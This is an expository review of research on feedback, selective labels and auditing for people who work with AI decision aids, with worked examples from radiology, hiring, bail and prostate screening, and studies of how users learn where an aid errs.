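Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies (2,183 participants) that compared error management training with other training. They report the advantage as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, d determines what share of the comparison group the average error-management trainee would outscore.

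| Comparison | d | Share of comparison group beaten |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 | 67% |
| Tests after training | 0.56 | 71% |
| Tests on tasks similar to the training | 0.20 | 58% |
| Tests on structurally different tasks | 0.80 | 79% |
| Compared with exploration without encouragement of errors | 0.19 | 58% |

The method had no significant advantage during training itself, so an organisation that judged it by people's performance in practice sessions could wrongly abandon it.

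Both exploration and encouragement seem to matter. In studies where both groups explored freely and only the encouragement differed, encouragement added 0.19. Error management training had a larger advantage over step-by-step instruction, which includes neither. The contribution of exploration is less certain because the estimate comes mainly from comparing different sets of studies. In an earlier study, Keith and Frese found that error management training taught people to control their frustration and to plan and check their own work, which may be why it helps most with unfamiliar problems.

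The 0.80 is probably optimistic for decision aids. Of the 24 studies, 18 taught people to use new software, three taught database searching and three used computerised decision tasks. When a study had tests of different difficulty, Keith and Frese counted only the hardest, where their theory predicts the largest benefit. Two of the less favourable studies also seem closer to work with a decision aid than the software courses do. In the one on database searching, people with step-by-step training did better by about 0.75 standard deviations. In the one on a decision task, people told to avoid errors did better by 0.50.

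The type of feedback could explain some of these differences. Someone learning a word processor can see at once whether she has managed to insert a table, but someone searching a database can't easily tell whether she has missed relevant records. Keith and Frese found a clear benefit (0.56) when the task itself made errors obvious and no significant benefit when it did not, though the difference between the two groups of studies was not significant (p = 0.08). A radiologist who overlooks a bleed usually gets no sign that she has missed it, so encouraging her to learn from errors will not help unless someone also supplies the right answer.

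### Learning from other people's errors

Serious errors are too rare for everyone to learn from their own. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Joung and colleagues in which trainee firefighters studied stories based on real incidents. Trainees whose stories included mistakes by the person in charge later identified more problems in new scenarios than those who read only success stories.

The average benefit is much smaller. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared worked examples containing errors with correct examples or ordinary problem-solving. The examples with errors had an average advantage of 0.136 standard deviations, enough to put the average learner who studied them ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. The advantage was larger when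 learners had to explain the error themselves or were given an explanation. A radiology department would therefore probably learn little from a circulated list of last month's missed bleeds. The evidence better supports asking each radiologist why a colleague might have overlooked a bleed, and then explaining what the signs were.

### Feedback that makes people worse

Feedback can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, analysed 607 results from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but reduced it in over a third of cases, more than would be expected by chance.

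Kluger and DeNisi found no average difference between the effects of feedback about failure and feedback about success, so protecting people from bad news would not solve this problem. The effect seems to depend more on where feedback directs attention. According to *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, large gains are likely when the task is familiar and the feedback helps people learn, directs attention to the gap between their work and a standard, and avoids cues that make them think about themselves. For example, telling a radiologist that she overlooked blood along the inside of the skull directs her attention to the scan, while telling her that she ranks in the bottom quarter of her department directs it to her reputation.

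Kluger and DeNisi identified these conditions by comparing studies that differed in many ways, so the evidence for them is weaker than if an experiment had varied only the message. The findings are still a good reason to pilot a feedback system, because well-intended feedback that helps on average can still do harm.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

People can learn the wrong lesson even from accurate feedback. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid. His predictions always came true, which seemed to confirm his skill, but he was spreading the disease with his hands.

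A learning environment is kind when the cases people learn from match the cases they will later judge, apart from random variation, and wicked when the two differ systematically. In a wicked environment, more experience may not help. Hogarth and colleagues illustrate the possible mismatches with the example of a manager who selects staff by test score, and similar mismatches can arise with decision aids.

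| Type of environment | Hiring | Work with a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Kind, with random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Four out of five cases with a 20% risk turn out to be harmless |
| Wicked: some cases are missing | Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done | Nobody follows up the scans that the aid and the radiologist both cleared |
| Wicked: the cases change | The best graduates stop applying, and the manager doesn't know | Younger patients go elsewhere, and the aid raises more false alarms among those who remain |
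| Wicked: the decision changes the outcome | People who are hired get excellent mentors | Early treatment prevents sepsis, so a correct flag looks like a false alarm |

Random error can make individual outcomes misleading even in a kind environment. Suppose that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so a reviewer should act on any case with a risk above 10%. She is right to act on cases with a 20% risk, but four in five of them will turn out to be harmless. She is also right to leave cases with a 5% risk alone, but one in twenty of them will be a miss. If she treated each bad outcome as a mistake, she would abandon a sound standard. Over many cases the rates would show that her standard is right, which is why Hogarth and colleagues still classify such environments as kind.

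When errors are rare, reviewers need a long time to see enough of them to learn from. In the 1,000-case example, 2 of the 884 unflagged cases had the condition. About half of reviewers would see no miss among their first 300 unflagged cases, even if they learned the outcome of every case.

Hogarth and colleagues recommend creating kind environments deliberately. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a simulated random process produce one outcome after another. Participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong.

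### Seeing outcomes only for selected cases

In many decisions, people learn the outcome only for the cases that someone selected. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people remain confident in their judgement when research finds it poor. Part of their explanation is that people have trouble looking for evidence that would prove them wrong, and that the outcomes they do see can keep their confidence high.

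This can happen without any skill. Suppose that 70% of 500 applicants would do a job well, and a manager hires 100 of them at random. About 70 succeed, and she may conclude that she is a good judge of people. If mentoring turns ten of the failures into successes, her choices look even better. She never sees how the 400 rejected applicants would have done, so she can't discover that about 280 of them, the same 70%, would also have done well.

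In 1979, Texas legislation forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 applicants whom it had rejected, largely because of their interviews. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* recounts that by the end of medical school and a further year of training, these students had done about as well as the others in academic and clinical work and were no more likely to have dropped out. Without the legislation, the school would have seen only the successes of the applicants it chose.

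Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, tested such selective feedback. Some participants learned the outcome of every decision, while others learned it only after positive decisions, much as a manager sees the performance only of the people they hire. Participants with full feedback performed best, but the difference was small after 300 decisions. The psychological effect may therefore be weaker than the hiring example suggests, at least in a laboratory task with hundreds of quick decisions.

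Selective feedback did shift people's standards. When 50% or 80% of cases were truly positive, people who saw outcomes only for their positive decisions made fewer positive decisions. The results partly support the explanation that when people don't see an outcome, they assume it was the one they expected. For example, a manager who wrongly hires someone finds out, but if she wrongly rejects someone, she would assume she was right, so she would learn only from her mistaken hires.

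Parole boards face a similar imbalance. They hear when someone they released commits a crime, but they can't learn that someone they kept in prison would have been harmless. This could help explain why the New York board in Laqueur and Copus's study refused to release many low-risk people, although fear of blame would have the same effect. A baggage screener discovers her false alarms when she opens bags but usually doesn't find out about weapons she missed, so by the same reasoning she would open too few bags. But Stewart and colleagues found that when only 20% of cases were positive, selective feedback slowed learning without lowering the final rate of positive decisions. Weapons are far rarer than that, so the experiment gives little guidance about airport security.

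Telling people that some outcomes are missing may not be enough. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) ran experiments in which people formed beliefs from a selected part of the evidence. Some corrected fully for the selection, but many answered exactly as if the unseen evidence did not exist.

### Requirements for a decision aid

These findings support several requirements for feedback on work with a decision aid. All are inferred from classroom and laboratory studies, and experiments with feedback on AI advice test them more directly.

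The person should commit to a judgement, and preferably state her confidence, before she sees the aid's output. Otherwise she may later be unable to tell whether an error was hers or the aid's. The hypercorrection effect also suggests that feedback should start with the errors she was surest about, because she is most likely to remember those corrections. The evidence for this effect comes from quizzes with undisputed answers, so the inference is weaker for a diagnosis that specialists disagree about.

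Feedback should start by asking the person what she thinks went wrong, then give the right answer and the reason for it. For a missed bleed, that means going back to the scan to find the signs. If there were no signs and the decision was sound given what anyone could have known, the feedback should confirm this and give the rate of such outcomes in similar cases, so that she does not change her standard because of one unlucky outcome. The evidence for explaining errors comes mainly from experiments in education, while the advice to separate the decision from its outcome follows from probability.

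People also need to practice on cases where errors harm nobody. Trainers can choose cases with well-established answers and include far more of the aid's misses than ordinary work does. A set of 40 unflagged scans might include ten with a bleed, so that everyone sees several. Because that 25% is over a hundred times the rate among unflagged cases in the 1,000-case example, trainers should state the real rate, or staff may start to distrust every unflagged scan. Research on error management training, mainly in software courses, supports letting people explore and make errors in such sessions, but it gives no reason to tolerate avoidable errors with patients.

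Finally, feedback has to cover both misses and false alarms, including cases on which nobody acted. An organisation can follow up a random sample of those cases or estimate the unseen errors statistically. Feedback should also report the two types of error in proportion to their cost. At the middle threshold in the 1,000-case example, someone who copied the aid would make 98 false alarms and 2 misses, which do equal harm if a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm. But if she received one message per error, 98 would suggest that she was too cautious and only 2 that she was not cautious enough. A monthly summary of the total cost of each type would correct this impression, though none of these experiments tested one.

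## Finding the errors that ordinary work does not reveal

Staff check the cases an aid flags, so they usually discover its false alarms. If the aid doesn't flag a case and nobody else is worried about it, staff don't investigate further and never learn whether the case had the condition. An organisation's records can therefore show hundreds of false alarms and almost no misses, even if the aid misses a third of the cases it should flag.

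### Verification bias and selective labels

Verification bias arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a certain level, often 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in men below it.

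Their invented example of a cancer scan shows how large the distortion can be.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |

Doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and found 50 cancers. They biopsied 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and found 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan therefore detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Applying the same cancer rates to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The correction assumes that the 40 patients were typical of the 400. If doctors chose them because something else looked wrong, the true sensitivity is higher than 57%.

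The American Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial avoided much of this problem by asking men to have a biopsy after seven years even if their tests had been normal. *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level* (Coltman, Crawford and colleagues, 2004) reports that biopsies found cancer in 449 (15.2%) of 2,950 men who had never had a PSA level above 4.0 or an abnormal physical examination. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues used biopsies from the same trial in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* to estimate that a PSA cutoff of 4.1 catches only 20.5% of cancers.

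This is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, so false alarms stay hidden and misses come to light, as in parole decisions. In police searches, misses are hidden again. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) points out that the data show whether someone carried contraband only if officers searched him. A designer should therefore ask which decision reveals the outcome, instead of assuming that misses are always hidden.

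Rereading a jailed defendant's file cannot reveal what he would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, instead uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose that judges receive similar defendants, and that a lenient judge releases 90 in 100 while a stricter one releases 80. The court knows the outcomes of the lenient judge's 90, and the algorithm picks 10 of them to jail. An evaluator can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the stricter judge's 80. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this approach has shown that algorithms can outperform some judges. The method reveals nothing about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

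Statistical corrections are also unreliable for that group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that standard methods need every case to have some chance of a known outcome, which fails if, for example, the law bars some defendants from bail. It proposes assuming that experts are right about cases on which they consistently agree. This assumption supplies the missing outcomes, but it also hides any error that all the experts share.

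### Auditing the cleared cases

Misses are easier to find when someone can still examine the case. A cleared case is one that the aid did not flag and nobody investigated. An organisation can take the following steps to estimate how many cleared cases are misses.

1. Draw a random sample of cleared cases and record each one's chance of selection.
2. Have qualified people review the sample without seeing the aid's output.
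3. Divide each miss they find by its chance of selection, so that a miss from a group sampled at 1 in 30 counts as 30.
4. Follow the cases for long enough to pick up outcomes that appear late.

Suppose an aid flags 500 of 10,000 cases, and checks confirm that 200 of them have the condition. Reviewers examine 300 of the 9,500 cleared cases and find 3 with the condition. Each reviewed case represents about 32 cleared ones, so the estimate is 95 misses. The aid's sensitivity is then about 200 ÷ 295, or 68%. An evaluator who counted only the 3 misses found would calculate 200 ÷ 203, or 99%.

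The estimate is still very uncertain, which can matter for a decision. Three misses in 300 cleared cases gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 275 misses overall, or a sensitivity between 42% and 91%. At a cost ratio of 49, flagging every case is better if more than 2% of cleared cases have the condition. The estimate of 1% is below that limit, but the upper end of the interval, 2.9%, is above it.

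Finding no misses in a random sample of 300 cleared cases would not rule out many misses overall. If 95 of the 9,500 cleared cases had the condition, such a sample would contain none of them about 5% of the time. An evaluator who found none could therefore say with 95% confidence only that there were no more than about 95 misses, which again allows a sensitivity as low as 68%.

Published studies have overlooked this. Cronin and Vickers describe one such study, of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The reported corrected sensitivity was 100% because none of the women examined after a negative test had the disease. If one of them had had it, the figure would have fallen to 70%. By contrast, the estimate was stable in a heart-scan study with 32 known misses. The corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68%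 with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends mainly on the number of misses found. If reviewers examined 3,000 cleared cases and found 30 misses, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to about 60–76%. At ten minutes a case, that would take 500 hours instead of 50. An organisation can spread the work over a year, as long as the aid and its threshold stay the same.

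### Reviewers who do not see the aid's output

A reviewer who knows that the aid cleared a scan may rely on that result and repeat the miss she is supposed to find. If the audit includes only cleared scans, she can guess the aid's output without seeing it, so the organisation should mix in some flagged scans.

Other information can also sway reviewers. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, audited a language model that had labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. A person's judgements of whether a job was remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when she could see the salary as when she could not, although the difference was not conclusive. But hiding information can remove evidence. Deleting every sentence that mentioned pay also deleted the reference to remote work in 6% to 12% of advertisements.

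The reviewers' own errors affect the count too. If they find only three quarters of the cases with the condition, finding 3 implies that there are 4 in the sample and about 127 misses in total. Wrongly diagnosing the condition distorts the count more when the condition is rare. Reviewers who wrongly diagnosed just 1% of healthy cases would report about 3 misses in 300 even if the aid had made none. Someone should therefore confirm each apparent miss with a second independent reading or a definitive test before anyone multiplies the count by 32.

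### Which cases are missed

Many evaluators check only a sample of flagged cases, which can't show them the cases the model missed. In Farahat's data, about 95% of the advertisements that the model labelled as remote were remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. The long advertisements were for better-paid jobs, so within groups of similar jobs, the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low. About two thirds of that error came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed.

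This result comes from one model and one dataset, and nobody was using the labels to decide individual cases. But a hospital could have the same problem if most of the bleeds its aid missed were in patients with complicated scans. Auditors should count the misses and record how serious each one is. If the misses are worse on average than the cost ratio assumes, the designer has set the threshold too high.

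### Spending a limited budget

If auditors sample at random from all cleared cases, most of their effort goes to cases that are almost certainly harmless. They can instead group the cleared cases by score and sample the doubtful ones more heavily. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of company filings, did this with passages that language models had classified. In the main stage of its audit, people read 200 of the 447 borderline passages but only 350 of the 22,703 that no model had marked. Each borderline passage they read therefore represented about two such passages, and each unmarked one about 65.

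Suppose 40 of the 95 misses in the worked example are among 500 doubtful cases (8% of those cases) and the other 55 are among 9,000 low-scoring cases (0.6%). The table compares three ways to allocate 300 reviews.

| Reviews | Misses found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 95 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random from all cleared cases | 3 | ±54 |
| 150 doubtful, 150 low-scoring | 13 | ±58 |
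| 300 doubtful, none low-scoring | 24 | Cannot estimate the other 55 |

Splitting the reviews equally finds four times as many misses as a purely random sample and gives an estimate that is almost as precise. Sampling the doubtful cases even more heavily would find more misses but make the estimate less precise, since most of the uncertainty comes from the large low-scoring group. Farahat found the same, and in the largest unflagged group one reading represented as many as 300 advertisements.

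If a miss costs 49 times as much as a review, and reviewers reliably find the condition, it is worth reviewing any case with a risk above about 2%. All 500 doubtful cases exceed that risk, so the aid's threshold is too high and staff should be checking these cases routinely. The 150 low-scoring reviews find only about one miss, so their main value is information. When misses in one group cost more, more of the sample should come from that group. If two wards have equal numbers of patients and equal risk, but a miss costs three times as much in one of them, the most precise estimate of total harm comes from reviewing three times as many cases in that ward as in the other.

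Reviewing only doubtful cases overstates the aid's sensitivity. After checking all 500 doubtful cases, the organisation would know of 40 misses and might report a sensitivity of 200 ÷ 240, or 83%, instead of 68%. It would not find the misses among low-scoring cases, and weighting cannot correct for them because those cases had no chance of selection.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of review in a rule that adjusts its own confidence threshold. An expert reviews every case in which the aid's confidence is below the threshold, plus a small random share of the rest, such as 5%. At that rate, each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors above the threshold, so the rule raises the threshold and sends more cases to the expert. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the organisation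 spot-checks 5% of cases and can accept 10% of errors escaping review, each rise is 170 times as large as each fall. Without spot checks, the threshold could only fall, because the expert would never see an error above it.

Over time, the rule keeps the share of errors that escape review close to the target, even if the aid's confidence scores are poor. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With 5% spot checks and 100 expected errors, the share could be more than 20 percentage points from the target. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert is always right and that every review costs the same. The rule treats all errors alike, so a designer who cares mostly about misses would have to apply it to misses alone.

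### Reference labels that contain the aid's errors

An audit compares the aid's output with a reference label, the answer that evaluators accept as correct. If that label comes from ordinary records, it may contain the same errors. When the aid and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the hospital's records show no bleed. An evaluator who uses those records will count the miss as a correct result, and the next model, if trained on them, will learn to classify such scans as normal.

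Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, examined how much the choice of label matters. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an aid and once without. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the researchers had trained the aid on other X-rays and labels from the same repository. The students' accuracy against the repository's labels rose from 60.4% without the aid to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing those labels or the aid's answers, and judged 23 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

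Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images, where the aid moved students towards the repository's answer. On two other images, the panel saw osteoarthritis but the aid and the repository both classified them as free of it. Half of the students' final answers on these two images (51 of 102) agreed with the aid and counted as correct under the repository's labels. If a developer had used the students' answers to label these images for a new model, half of the labels would have repeated the aid's error. Some students might have made the same mistake without the aid.

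The study does not show that the aid and the repository shared a tendency to miss disease. On three further images, the aid agreed with the panel that disease was present, but students who accepted this were marked wrong under the repository's labels. The panel members often disagreed with each other, so their grades may be no closer to the truth than those labels. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the measured benefit depended on which experts supplied the labels.

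Faulty labels can also make an aid look worse than it is. In 86% of the model's apparent false alarms in Farahat's data, the job's text showed that it was remote and the employer had filled in the form wrongly. An auditor should therefore use labels from people who have not seen the aid's output, and report uncertain cases separately instead of forcing them into one category.

### Extra tests, registries and interval cancers

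Rereading a stored scan poses no direct risk to the patient. But the hospital has to decide beforehand who will contact her if the reviewers find something, because it would be unethical to record a treatable bleed and do nothing.

Some conditions need a more invasive test. According to the National Cancer Institute, the biopsies at the end of the prostate trial used a needle to remove at least six pieces of tissue. If a test seriously harmed one person in 100, finding three misses by testing 300 cleared people would seriously harm about three of them. People with normal results can reasonably refuse such a test, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

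*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* accepts that giving everyone the same definitive test may be unethical. It describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels, and the researchers followed the other 74 to see whether signs of a clot appeared. Follow-up spares patients the X-ray, but if a clot dissolves unnoticed, the scan's negative result will count as correct.

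Disease registries can extend follow-up to every cleared case without extra tests, and a national registry also includes patients who later go to another hospital. Breast screening programmes count interval cancers, as the MASAI trial did. This count includes some tumours that did not exist at screening and leaves out slow-growing ones that the aid missed.

Biopsies and follow-up can therefore give very different numbers of misses. Of the 2,950 men with normal results in the prostate trial, 449 (15.2%) had cancer, but only 67 (2.3%) had a cancer that looked aggressive under the microscope. A designer who treated all 449 as fatal misses would set the threshold far too low. Follow-up comes closer to counting the harmful misses, but interval cancers can take two years to appear, and by then the hospital may have replaced the aid. A blind review of a random sample can give a first estimate within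 weeks, which the hospital can later correct with registry data.

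## Teaching users where the aid fails

An audit shows an organisation where its aid goes wrong, but the errors will keep reaching final decisions unless the aid's users learn about them too. Users need to know how often the aid is wrong, and which kinds of case it gets wrong, so that they can correct it without rechecking everything.

### Feedback on an adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an adviser is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time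 or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with participants, and the researchers recorded whether they switched to its answer. As feedback, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

The table gives the share who switched in the fifth conversation, according to the adviser's earlier record.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
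|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students), conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 adults), language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback followed the always-wrong model less than the always-right one, but without feedback the model's record made no significant difference. Experiment 3 is the best evidence because the researchers assigned feedback at random, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times. The same pattern appeared with the one-line hints, which named an answer without arguing for it and are the closest to the output of most decision aids.

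People who received feedback adjusted only partly. In Experiment 1, 56% of the people who disagreed with the always-wrong model switched to its answer in the first conversation, and 35% did in the fourth. The figure rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because that conversation was about a question the participant was unsure of. In Experiment 3, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. One in five people still switched to the model's answer, after seeing it be wrong in all four earlier conversations.

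In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the always-wrong model as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. Designers therefore can't count on new users to be cautious.

Feedback can also make people more vulnerable to a rare error. In Experiment 3, the model always argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, even if it had been right until then. Among people who had talked to the always-right model, 67% of those with feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those without. The planned tests did not include this comparison, but the result is plausible because people with feedback had seen the model confirmed right four times and had learned to follow it without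 learning where it might fail. Most decision aids are right most of the time, so feedback on ordinary cases will mainly teach users to follow them.

### Learning the error boundary

An aid's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. A user's mental model is her idea of where that boundary lies. *Beyond accuracy* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, reports experiments on what makes an error boundary easy to learn.

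Online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an aid called Marvin. The researchers set the correct answers at random, so nobody could learn to spot defects. A worker could accept Marvin's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting the advice therefore made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). Workers saw the result after every object, so they could gradually learn where Marvin failed, such as on small circles.

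The researchers varied the boundary's simplicity by changing the number of feature combinations on which Marvin failed. A simple boundary had one combination, such as red squares, and a more complex one had two, such as red squares and small circles. Teams scored higher with the simple boundary. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, since each error then had more possible explanations. But for a given number of visible features, scores rose when the combination included more of them, which the researchers attribute to the errors becoming more specific. A rule about small red squares takes longer to discover than a rule about red squares, but users then have fewer objects to watch for.

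The researchers varied the randomness by letting Marvin get some objects inside the boundary right, or some outside it wrong. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of objects inside the boundary and none outside it, workers still improved with practice, although more randomness made learning harder. When it failed on 85% of objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half.

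The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Outside the boundary, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the version where Marvin never failed there. Workers had little to gain from learning the rule, and an occasional loss of 16 cents made a sound decision look like a mistake. Real aids probably resemble this version of the game most closely, because their errors rarely all fall into one well-defined group.

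Each version had only 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones, so ordinary users may learn more slowly. They will also see far fewer errors.

### Updates that make users' knowledge out of date

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to study what happens when an aid improves. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. For others, the update added errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

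Teams of users and a decision aid scored higher after an update that only removed the aid's errors. When the update added new errors, teams scored lower than those whose aid had stayed at 80% accuracy, because users had to relearn where the aid failed.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

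Suppose an aid reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, all of them from patients who have had brain surgery. A radiologist who knows this reads every such scan carefully, corrects all 100 errors, and follows the aid on the other scans. The maker then offers two updates that each reduce the errors to 60.

| | Old aid | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on scans after surgery | 100 | 60 | 0 |
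| Errors on other scans | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy of the aid | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| Compatibility with the old aid | – | 900 ÷ 900 = 100% | 840 ÷ 900 = 93% |
| Errors in final decisions | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With update B, the radiologist keeps checking scans that no longer need it and accepts 60 errors that she has no reason to expect.

The compatibility score counts a new miss and a new false alarm equally, so it can hide a harmful change. Moving the threshold is also an update from the user's point of view. In the 1,000-case example, raising it from middle to high increases accuracy from 90% to 94.7%, with a compatibility of 99.8% (898 ÷ 900). But the two new errors are both misses, so the aid no longer catches 2 of the 18 cases it caught before. A designer should therefore calculate compatibility separately for cases with the condition (here 16 ÷ 18, or 89%) and cases without it (100%).

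Retraining can change a model's errors far more. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The AUROC rose every time, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also got right, was only 40% to 76%. Few real updates add so much data, so compatibility may well be higher in practice.

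Developers can reduce new errors by adding a penalty to the training loss for errors on cases that the old model got right. According to *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a heavier penalty is likely to raise compatibility with the old model and lower accuracy. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

Organisations can't always choose when an update happens. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their early experiments, but OpenAI had withdrawn it by the fourth, so they switched to GPT-5. If a hospital's aid runs on another company's model, its staff's knowledge of the aid's errors could suddenly become outdated for the same reason.

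### Practice cases and written descriptions

An organisation can choose practice cases that reveal the error boundary, rather than wait for users to meet enough errors at work. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm for choosing them. It looks for groups of similar cases in which it is usually best to make the same choice, either using the aid or ignoring it. It then picks the example that would most reduce a user's errors if they applied its lesson to the whole group.

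For each example, the learner answers a question and then sees the correct answer and the aid's answer. She looks at two contrasting examples that help show how far the lesson applies, and writes a rule in her own words.

The researchers tested this on 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. A simulated aid was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group practised on nine examples chosen by the algorithm, another on examples chosen by an existing method, LIME, and a third had no practice. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback. The researchers scored the answers out of 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answers.

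The group with the new method averaged 58.2, the group without practice 57.6 and the LIME group 52.9. Practice therefore brought no clear overall benefit, although the test was harder for those who had practised because they had to decide whether to use the aid without seeing its answer. The group without practice could see the answer first.

Of the 50 people taught with the new method, 25 wrote correct rules about which topics the aid was good or bad on. They averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. Knowing the rules may have helped them, but careful people may also be better at both writing rules and answering questions. Half of the learners failed to work out the rule from nine examples, even though the aid's good and bad topics were perfectly separated, which is a reason to tell people the rule directly.

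*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) combines practice with written rules. A language model describes each group of cases, then revises the description using cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out. After practising on a case from the group, the learner reads the description, a recommendation to use or ignore the aid, and how accurate people and the aid are on such cases. At the end, the learner repeats every lesson she got wrong.

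Before practising, she also receives a card that summarises the aid's performance. For an aid that detects traffic lights in blurred photographs, the card gives an accuracy of 86% on images with no traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 90% on images with more than five. The aid therefore raises false alarms on 14% of images with no lights and misses the lights in 38% of images with one to four. But a user can't know that an image has one to four traffic lights before she has decided whether it has any. The card also gives an accuracy of 75% in daytime or overcast weather. This differs less from the average of 78%, but she can see the weather before she decides.

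Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested describing an aid's weaknesses to users without giving them practice. They asked 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group had no aid, a second had an aid, and a third had the aid plus a warning whenever an item was of a type the aid handled badly, for example, that the aid was only 20% accurate on that type. The aid was right on 95% of ordinary items, 40% of items of one weak type and 20% of items of another.

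People with both the aid and the descriptions did better on reviews and birds than people without an aid, but not on satellite images. They did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who had only the aid. The clearest benefit came with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the aid's answer did worse on these than people without an aid, and adding the description removed that harm.

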